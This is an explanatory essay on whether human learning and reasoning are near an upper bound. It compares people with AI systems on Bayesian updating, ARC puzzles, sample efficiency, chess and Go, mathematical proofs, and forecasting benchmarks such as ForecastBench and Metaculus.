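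Like people, these models have trouble updating at once but can do it in a series of steps. They often spent thousands of words rechecking an answer that was already correct. Their success with reasoning is therefore not evidence of fast updating. The evidence that fast updating is possible comes from networks trained specifically for it, such as TabPFN and the small transformers.

Models that do very well overall can still be weak at updating on evidence. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with the errors concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge.

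### Where the hypotheses come from

The small transformers were trained on one type of problem at a time, and the models in the protein task received a complete list of possibilities. Updating is harder when a system is given less of the problem. Filbry and colleagues also had models play 20 Questions, in which the hidden answer could be any animal, so the models had to keep adding animals to their list of possibilities. Even with reasoning, the best model kept its probabilities mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

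*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received a list of past cases, each with its features and outcome, and estimated the probability of the outcome in a new case. With reasoning switched on, they were perfect when cases had at most one feature, but they made errors as the number rose to three and then five.

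The outcome in these problems depended only on how many features a case had, but the instructions didn't say so. Some models may have answered as if it mattered which features were present. Suppose the new case has two of the five features. The list contains 50 cases with two features, but on average only five with the same two, so a model that counts only exact matches ignores most of the evidence. The errors shrank when the researchers scored the answers as if the particular features did matter, so the models had probably updated reasonably well, but under a different hypothesis from the researchers'.

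Müller and colleagues' method can't easily produce a network that chooses good hypotheses for open-ended questions, because someone has to write the program that generates the training examples. To train a network to forecast wars this way, researchers would need a program that generates realistic histories, in which wars happen about as often as they really do and for the right reasons. If the program were wrong, the network would learn to update correctly on false assumptions, like the politician who treated a poll of 100 people as equal to a poll of 900.

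Language models may partly avoid this problem, since their training text describes the real world. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning, explains how predicting the next word can amount to Bayesian updating. If text comes from many sources and subjects, a good predictor has to infer what kind of text it is reading from the words so far. But real models only partly pass tests of this idea. For instance, reordering the same examples can change their predictions, though it should make no difference.

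Language models may also fail to use the knowledge they have. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searched for the best combination of experimental conditions, and the first batch of results seemed to replace most of their prior beliefs.

In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, good assumptions could matter more than exact updating. The Bayesian program treated all preferences as equally common and assumed that travellers always chose according to their preferences. That was true of the simulated travellers, but many of the 500 real people who replaced them made choices that didn't fit their stated preferences. With real people, some of the language models that had learned from the program made better recommendations than it did. Even models with no extra training did well with real people from the start. Such models often assume that everyone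 wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. That assumption was a good prior for real people, although it was wrong for the simulated travellers.

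## How efficiently people learn from a few examples

The small transformer needed 6.4 million practice sequences to learn to track a hidden process, while most people can pick up a new card game in a few rounds. People seem to be more sample-efficient, meaning they need less experience to reach a given level of skill. That apparent advantage is the basis of the strongest case that human intelligence is already near an upper bound, and Chollet has made that case most fully.

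### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also work on other subjects.

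Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without some of its finer terms, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Value is how much the task matters, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the learner practised. Prior knowledge is what the learner already knew about the task, and experience is the relevant new information it received. Suppose three learners reach the same skill at a new game. The first started with 2 units of knowledge and needed 2 units of experience. The second also started with 2 units of knowledge but needed 6 of experience. The third needed no experience because a programmer had built in 8 units of knowledge. On this game, the second and third each score half as much as the first.

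In a post that Towell answered in April 2026, Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Evidence contains a limited amount of information, so a learner that already extracts nearly all of it has little left to gain. He therefore compares progress to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. The comparison depends on the assumption that human learning is already close to the bound. If people learn with 90% of the maximum efficiency, the best possible learner would need 10% less experience to reach the same skill, but if they learn with 1% of it, the best possible learner would need 99% less.

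Machines also have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall. Chollet treats these as separate from intelligence and describes them as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools", such as calculators and notebooks.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles, to measure this kind of efficiency. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as colouring the largest shape blue, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, the puzzles require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, so education should give nobody much of an advantage.

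The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest scores, which the foundation released on 4 December 2026.

| Version | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
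|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 85% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 60% | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 91% (competition winner, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

The human figures are not comparable with one another. The 60% is an average, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that it is unclear which set of puzzles it refers to. On ARC-AGI-3, people have solved every game. An AI system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than a human benchmark. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score for an AI model was still only 7.78% in July 2026.

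Costs have fallen too. When o3 beat the human average on ARC-AGI-1, it used thousands of dollars' worth of computing per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition spent $0.20 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 solved 53% at $1.90 per puzzle. Human testers received $5 per puzzle, plus at least $115 for turning up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in twelve hours, using four graphics cards and no internet connection.

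Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model, which controls what the model can remember between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with notes alone, 81.2%.

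Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, but in the 2026 results as a whole, little remains of the human lead that once supported Chollet's claim. This doesn't refute the claim, because a machine can catch up with people whether or not people are near the bound. But the results do show that the median person could have learned most of those games in fewer moves, at least with Astra's prior knowledge.

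That knowledge came from an enormous amount of training, which Chollet's definition counts to the extent that it was relevant to the games. Small networks trained from scratch allow a stricter test. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million parameters had reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2. Networks like these may practise on large numbers of artificial puzzles, so training from scratch doesn't always mean learning from few examples. On this evidence, people are still ahead of machines that start without knowledge, but the machines are improving quickly.

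### The words a child hears

The comparison with language models seems to favour people even more. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. Meta trained its 2024 language model, Llama 3, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

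Much of this gap comes from what AI companies were trying to build. Text is cheap, and they used it to teach Llama 3 about law, chemistry and many languages, which no 13-year-old has mastered. A fair comparison of sample efficiency needs learners at the same level of skill, and the gap shrinks when researchers aim for something closer to a child's knowledge of language. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the winning type of network learned from 100 million words and did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions, although it went over the same text hundreds of times.

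Children also learn from more than words. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If a million bits per second leave the retina, as the figures in the previous discussion of processing speed suggest, the child's brain has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 1,000,000 = about 58 trillion bits

or 7 terabytes. Llama 3's training text comes to about 60 terabytes, so by this measure the model received only eight or nine times as much. However, most of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children also become fluent speakers. Sight therefore can't account for most of the difference in how many words children and models need.

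### What people know before they start

A learner who needs only a few examples may be using each one very well, or may have known most of the answer beforehand. Suppose a game follows one of 1,048,576 possible rules, and each round eliminates half of those that remain. A learner who makes perfect use of every round needs 20 rounds if they start with no idea which rule is right, but only three if they already know it is one of eight.

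In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues, including Griffiths, tested how much such knowledge helps people learn a video game quickly. The players had no instructions, but the game was full of familiar things such as ladders, keys and spikes, and they typically finished it in about two minutes. The researchers then changed only the graphics. Some versions replaced the familiar objects with plain blocks of colour. Others made it hard to tell which parts of the screen were objects, or made things of the same kind look different from one another. When the researchers hid most of these clues, players took more than 20 minutes to finish.

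General expectations mattered more than knowing what a key or a ladder is for. The most useful expectations were that the world contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike. The researchers also tested a learning program on two versions of a game, one with familiar graphics and one with unfamiliar graphics. People took about twice as long on the unfamiliar version, but the program did about equally well on both because it had no expectations about what the graphics meant.

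So prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster at this game. The full effect may be larger, because even players of the hardest version knew that pressing a key would probably move something and that a game has a goal. Still, 20 minutes is very little practice compared with the millions of moves that learning programs of the time often needed. The experiment shows that prior knowledge explains a large part of human efficiency, but not whether it explains all of it.

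Some of this knowledge comes from childhood and some from evolution. A network that begins with random connections has to learn during training what a baby inherits, so comparing its training data with one child's experience is unfair to the network. The baby's brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years in which animals with worse brains left fewer descendants. If every animal's life in that process counts as training, human intelligence took far more experience to produce than any AI system has had.

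But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, as Byrnes argued from the small number of genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Only part of that affects the brain. By comparison, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. So people are more likely to inherit a good way of learning and a few simple circuits.

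Chollet's definition counts the information a learner starts with, but not how many lives evolution took to select it. By that measure, people could be very efficient learners even after counting what they inherit. But engineers can also look for better ways of learning, and finding one may greatly reduce the data machines need. Even today's networks don't start from nothing, because researchers have spent decades choosing designs that learn well.

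A fully trained model is a closer match for an adult trying a new game, since both already know a great deal when they start. On ARC-AGI-3, which is roughly this comparison, the best models now learn at least as quickly as most people.

### Does the bound depend on the problems?

One of Towell's objections to Chollet relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet himself had used in a 2017 essay against the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The theorem has little force in the real world, because the real world presents only a narrow selection of all possible problems.

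Problems in physics, medicine and engineering share many regularities, so one learner can be good at most of them, including ones its ancestors never met. But the weaker point behind Towell's objection still holds. Chollet's formula averages over a chosen set of tasks, so the distance to the bound can change with the choice of tasks.

The choice of tasks is a particular problem for the evidence from ARC. ARC Prize describes its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and it adjusts the difficulty of the ARC-AGI-3 games by testing them on people. People would tend to score well on tasks chosen this way even if they learned much less efficiently than is possible. ARC has been a good way to find weaknesses in AI, but people's high scores on it are poor evidence that human learning is close to the best possible.

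Chollet's opponents mostly accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, agrees but argues that there are still levels AI hasn't reached. A mind could be better than ours at nearly every task that matters, even if an "IQ of 10,000" is meaningless.

### Can notes replace a larger working memory?

Towell also objects that a notebook stores facts but doesn't help anyone relate hundreds of them at once. The main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts affect one another at the same time. Biologists worked on predicting these shapes for decades with notes, databases and supercomputers. Towell thinks they failed because the problem can't be divided into pieces small enough for human working memory.

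Experiments with AI models support part of this objection. Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 with its own notes than with its earlier reasoning preserved. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The two settings described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let the model keep its reasoning and compress long histories. These results show that notes can leave out something important, but not that the models did worse because they couldn't relate many variables at once. They may have failed to write down what they would need later.

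Better external tools can recover much of the loss. Frieder's system records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable bits of code in files, and it scored 76% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 scored 13% without this method and 95% with it. The model was the same in both cases, but part of the improvement came from replaying games with low scores and keeping the better result.

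The best defense of Chollet's point is therefore that people's tools can calculate as well as store information. A scientist with 500 variables doesn't have to compare them a few at a time, because a statistics program can fit them all together. People also built AlphaFold and can use its predictions. But if AlphaFold counts as a human tool, so does any AI system that people can operate, however much more capable it is than its users. Chollet's point then remains true, but it doesn't support the idea that machines can't go far beyond the human mind. The scientist also may not understand how the program reached its answer, and so may be unable to use the same reasoning elsewhere.

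### Has anyone measured the distance to the optimum?

Nobody has measured how close human learning in general comes to the best possible. Chollet's formula expresses knowledge and experience in terms of the shortest computer programs that would solve a task, and no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Solomonoff induction, which Towell names as the optimum, has the same problem. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique of Chollet's definition, points out that he proves no theorems about the definition and calls its formal version unconvincing. Chollet's claim that people are already close to the optimum is his judgement, and he has not calculated how close they are.

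ARC scores can't supply the missing number, because each puzzle comes with a fixed set of examples. A 10-by-10 grid in ten colours can carry up to

100 × log₂ 10 = about 332 bits

Choosing among a million equally likely rules takes only about 20 bits of information, so an ideal observer might need just one example where a person is given three. If the examples are very alike, it might need all three. The person's score would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether an ideal observer could have managed with fewer examples. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, but a score of 100% means matching human performance, not finishing in the fewest moves a perfect learner would need.

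The program CompressARC uses a practical version of the theoretical ideal. It looks for the shortest description of a single puzzle and learns from nothing else. ARC Prize reports that it scores about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. People do far better, but they bring prior knowledge to the puzzles, and CompressARC can find only descriptions its network can express. The best possible learner could therefore get at least this much from one puzzle, but how much more is unknown.

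Researchers can measure the distance on simpler tasks. In the flight-booking experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the final scores were 47% for people and 81% for the Bayesian program, against 33% for guessing, so the volunteers achieved only

(47 − 33) / (81 − 33) = about 29%

of the possible improvement over guessing. This was learning from a few examples, and people were nowhere near the optimum. The program did have an advantage, because its designers had told it exactly how the simulated travellers made their choices, while the volunteers had to rely on what they knew about real ones.

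## Where machines have passed the best people, and where they have not

The volunteers in the flight-booking task were not experts, so we can learn little from their scores about how far the best people fall short of the best possible performance. Researchers can measure that gap most directly in games, because computers can sometimes work out perfect play. Mathematics has no perfect score, but machines have now solved problems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The hardest case is forecasting world events, which is the real-world skill closest to Bayesian updating.

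### Chess and Go

Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from every checkmate, recording whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. In 2016, the computer scientists Ashton Anderson and Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan used solved positions with up to six pieces to find mistakes in millions of games, including many between grandmasters. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

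Even the grandmasters blundered. The difficulty of the position, measured by the share of possible moves that would be blunders, predicted blunders better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. In some positions stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, perhaps because they relied on a rule of thumb that usually works.

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but handicaps give a rough idea of how much better than the best people it is possible to play. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander writes that when computers first overtook people, a one-pawn handicap put the best players ahead again. Programs can now give away about 2.4 pawns. Alexander estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Perfect play may be even stronger than today's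 programs.

In 2023, Minkyu Shin and three colleagues, including Griffiths, published a study of 5.8 million moves that professional Go players had made since 1950. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. The quality of the moves hardly changed for more than 60 years, then rose soon after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in 2016. Some of the improvement came from copying the programs' openings, but moves that nobody had played before got better too. So for decades professionals had played well below the best possible level, and even below what people could achieve.

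Much of the machines' lead in Go comes from speed. AlphaGo's developers rated its versions on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The version that beat Lee scored 3,739. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, scored 5,185, but only 3,055 when it had to choose moves without looking ahead. Its instant judgement was good, but it needed to examine a huge number of possible continuations to play far better than people.

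### Two mathematical proofs

Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

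Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The solution proves that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find it. How much people contributed is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

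Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The number and speed of the agents could therefore explain the Navier–Stokes proof, even if none of them reasoned better than a good mathematician.

The Riemann proof is stronger evidence of better reasoning. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At 100 lines a day, a person would need about 465 years to write it. But Michael Rubinstein, who checked the proof, also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which would take about two years at the same rate. People could have written that much, but in 167 years they had not found a way to prove the hypothesis. Claude may still have found the proof by trying far more approaches than a person could, rather than by choosing better ones.

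Both results show that it was possible to do better than the best mathematicians, but not how much further improvement is possible, because nobody can calculate what a perfect mathematician would have proved by now.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting has a perfect score, but no one could reach it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance. The Brier score for that forecast is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens, and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If events like this one really do happen 80% of the time, the average score is

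0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

Always answering 100% would give an average of 0.20, and always answering 50% would give 0.25. The forecaster who says 80% can't improve without more information, and neither can an ideal observer with the same evidence. In general, if the ideal observer's probability is p and the forecaster's is f, the forecaster's average score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is unavoidable error, and the second is the room for improvement. In this example, a forecast of 70% scores 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. For a real election, researchers can see the 0.17 but can't separate it into the two parts, because they don't know p.

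In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think most of the error in many fields is already unavoidable, and that chess is unusual in leaving so much room to do better than people. They named forecasting as a test, and predicted that AI would "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams and people with simple automated tools, at predicting geopolitical events such as elections.

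### ForecastBench

The main test of the prediction so far is ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, people whose records put them among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and the institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, coined the term "superforecaster". All the questions are about the future, so no AI can have read the answers. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from November 2025, had already described the system of the same name as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. But the answers to those questions were known by the time the system was tested, so they could have leaked to it.

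Half of the questions in each round come from databases and ask, for instance, whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and usually need more judgement about one-off events. Scores run from 0 to 100. According to Epoch AI, a forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and right scores 100.

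In January 2026, superforecasters still ranked first. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the superforecasters' lead over AI at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a margin of error from January 2026 to November 2027.

It happened sooner than the central estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were too close to superforecasters to tell apart. The best system, from a company called Cassi, searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute said the results were more consistent with parity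 than with an AI lead.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by the autumn, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models scored a little over 61. A score of 69 corresponds to a Brier score of roughly 0.10. As Harford remarks, everyone on the list is much closer to guessing than to perfection. But only someone who already knew the future could score 100, so the gap to 100 is larger than the room for improvement.

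### The human baseline

The superforecasters' score comes from July 2024, when 39 of them answered one set of questions. The AI systems have answered later sets, so the Institute has to adjust for how hard each set was, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In mid-October, Harford reported that the Institute was still gathering the forecasts. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result as the evidence for parity.

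Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the July announcement within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The company has a commercial interest in the question, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also about teams.

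A reader of an earlier announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute complained of the opposite bias, that the test compares one AI with a whole crowd. The superforecasters are scored on their median forecast, and the median of a crowd usually beats most of its members. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which is itself a small group of models.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test much judgement. Two of the Institute's examples are not much like predicting a war: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

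### Copying the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench tells forecasters the market's price as it stood ten days before their answers are due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays $1 means that traders think the event has about a 36% chance. A system could do well by handing the price back. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well, using more than 400,000 forecasts on questions that had been settled by August 2026:

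| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The models were barely better than guessing without the market price, and even when given it, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was clearly more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. Superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Dominus also tested these two separately, because other people had already singled them out, and in that test both beat the market by more than chance would easily explain.

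*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models and finds that superforecasters add far more information. It uses only one round of human forecasts.

So copying explains most of what ordinary language models achieve on these questions, but not all of what the best system achieves. Cassi's system does use the market price. When its own forecast is far from that price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues found that this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. But the superforecasters saw the price too, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right", so both they and the system were improving on a forecast that other people had made.

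The table also shows that the superforecasters beat the market on the 57 settled market questions from 2024, with a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100. The market's forecasts were therefore not the best possible, although 57 questions is a small sample.

The Financial Times ran a smaller test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters regularly beat the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they were 100% sure of a cut, the market put the probability in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But going from 92% to 100% on one correct forecast improves a Brier score by only 0.006, so it would take many such decisions to establish a real advantage.

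### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids several of these problems. It asks professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in the same season, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each, and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so they worked more like a team than the superforecasters on ForecastBench had. Metaculus compared their combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

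For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, as if the professionals had given the true outcome 50% and the bots only 41%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. For the summer season, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26, which is like 50% against 49.9%. The professionals were ahead in every season, but in the last two their lead was too small to distinguish from luck.

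The best individuals are still people, but their lead has narrowed. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

The Metaculus Cup is an open competition in which luck matters more. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Partway through the summer Cup, one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that on 20 August a different bot was leading and AI held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

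De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks the bots' main advantage is the amount of research they can do, rather than better judgement. A bot can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because they have no time for that kind of analysis. Speed also explains some of the large profits that AI developers report from prediction markets, since a bot can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week.

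Combining more bots helps less than one might expect. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12, far worse than the best ten. Longer reasoning seems to help. Metaculus tested two versions of each of eight language models, and the version that reasoned for longer did better in all eight cases.

AI also remains weaker on conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts matter most for choosing a policy, and people who update well should be good at them, because a condition is a piece of imagined evidence.

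### Reeves and Alexander on the room at the top

Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case" in July 2026. If AI levels off at the human level in forecasting, it might do the same in persuasion and research. If it goes far beyond people, he thinks we should expect it to do so elsewhere too.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, disagrees with both sides in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. Reeves argues that most events people want to predict are about as unpredictable as next month's weather. A match between two good teams, for example, is close to a coin toss, so even a superintelligence could do little better than giving the favourite 60%. Reeves expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting and vastly better at most other things.

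His evidence is a study he co-wrote in 2010, which compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models. One model for American football used only home advantage and the teams' recent records. The markets' errors were 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. If thousands of people betting real money improve so little on simple models, there may be little room for better predictions.

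Alexander replied that small percentages can hide useful gains. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on home advantage had improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved on that by another 0.4, half as much as the gain from the records. Sports leagues also try to keep matches unpredictable through salary caps and rules that give weak teams the first choice of new players, while politics has no such rules. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in Reeves's sports data.

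Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated part of this. They repeated the football analysis using only games between a winning team and a losing one, and the markets still had only a small advantage, with a typical error of 13.0 to 13.2 points compared with 13.5 for the simple model. Alexander's figure of 0.13 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It includes easy questions, on which anyone can beat a guess of 50%, and it measures how much error people have already removed, which doesn't show how much of the rest is avoidable.

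To estimate the limit, Alexander used a scale on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team somewhere between 40 and 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He then made three guesses by analogy:

- If AI improves on people by as much as markets improved on Reeves's simple models, it will reach 56.
- If it improves on the best team by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65.
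- If top forecasters are as far from the limit as top chess players are, it will reach 85.

None of these measures the limit. The third is especially doubtful because chess has no hidden information or randomness, so a perfect player would know the result of every position. Even a perfect forecaster would have to give many events a probability of 60%. Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top humans.

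The two disagree less about numbers than the titles of their posts suggest. Alexander worked out what his guesses would mean for an event that a market puts at 50% and that later happens. The best possible AI would put it at 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the guess. Reeves might call 54% "slightly superhuman", while Alexander would be "very excited" by it.

Reeves also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what a plateau in forecasting would show. They see forecasting as typical and chess as the exception. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception, and compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. AI can't beat people at Candy Land, but that isn't evidence about the limits of AI. If Reeves is right, a plateau in forecasting would confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction without supporting the general view behind it.

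### A limit, or a stage on the way

AI would match people if people were already close to the limit. It would also match them for a while if they were far below it, because a system that starts out worse than people and keeps improving has to pass their level at some point. Suppose people and AI both have a Brier score of 0.10. There is almost nothing left to gain if the ideal observer would score 0.095 on the same questions, but half of the error is avoidable if it would score 0.05.

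The next year or two should help to separate these cases. The best AI's Brier score improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025. If that continues, AI should have a clear lead by the second half of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor will then have been wrong, provided that the questions are geopolitical and the people can work as a team. If AI stays level with people while it keeps improving at mathematics and programming, their view will look much stronger. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer by July 2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

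In the spring 2026 comparison, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Reducing that to one point would take around 1,300 questions.

A plateau near the human level could still have causes unrelated to the limit, because AI reads the same news as people and often starts from prices that people set. One way to check is to see whether AI and people agree. Two forecasters who are both close to the limit must give nearly the same probabilities. If they are equally accurate but often disagree, neither is at the limit, because the average of their forecasts will be more accurate than either one. For example, if an event has an 80% chance and one forecaster says 70% while the other says 90%, each has an average Brier score of 0.17, but the average of their forecasts scores 0.16. Metaculus found in spring that its two best bots did better together than the top one did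 alone, so the top bot had room to improve. Combining the best bots with the best professionals would test the professionals in the same way.

Forecasters can also agree and be wrong. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. These famous mathematical problems include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise proves little, since 5% events do happen, but a run of errors in the same direction is harder to explain by chance. Some experts doubt there is anything to explain.

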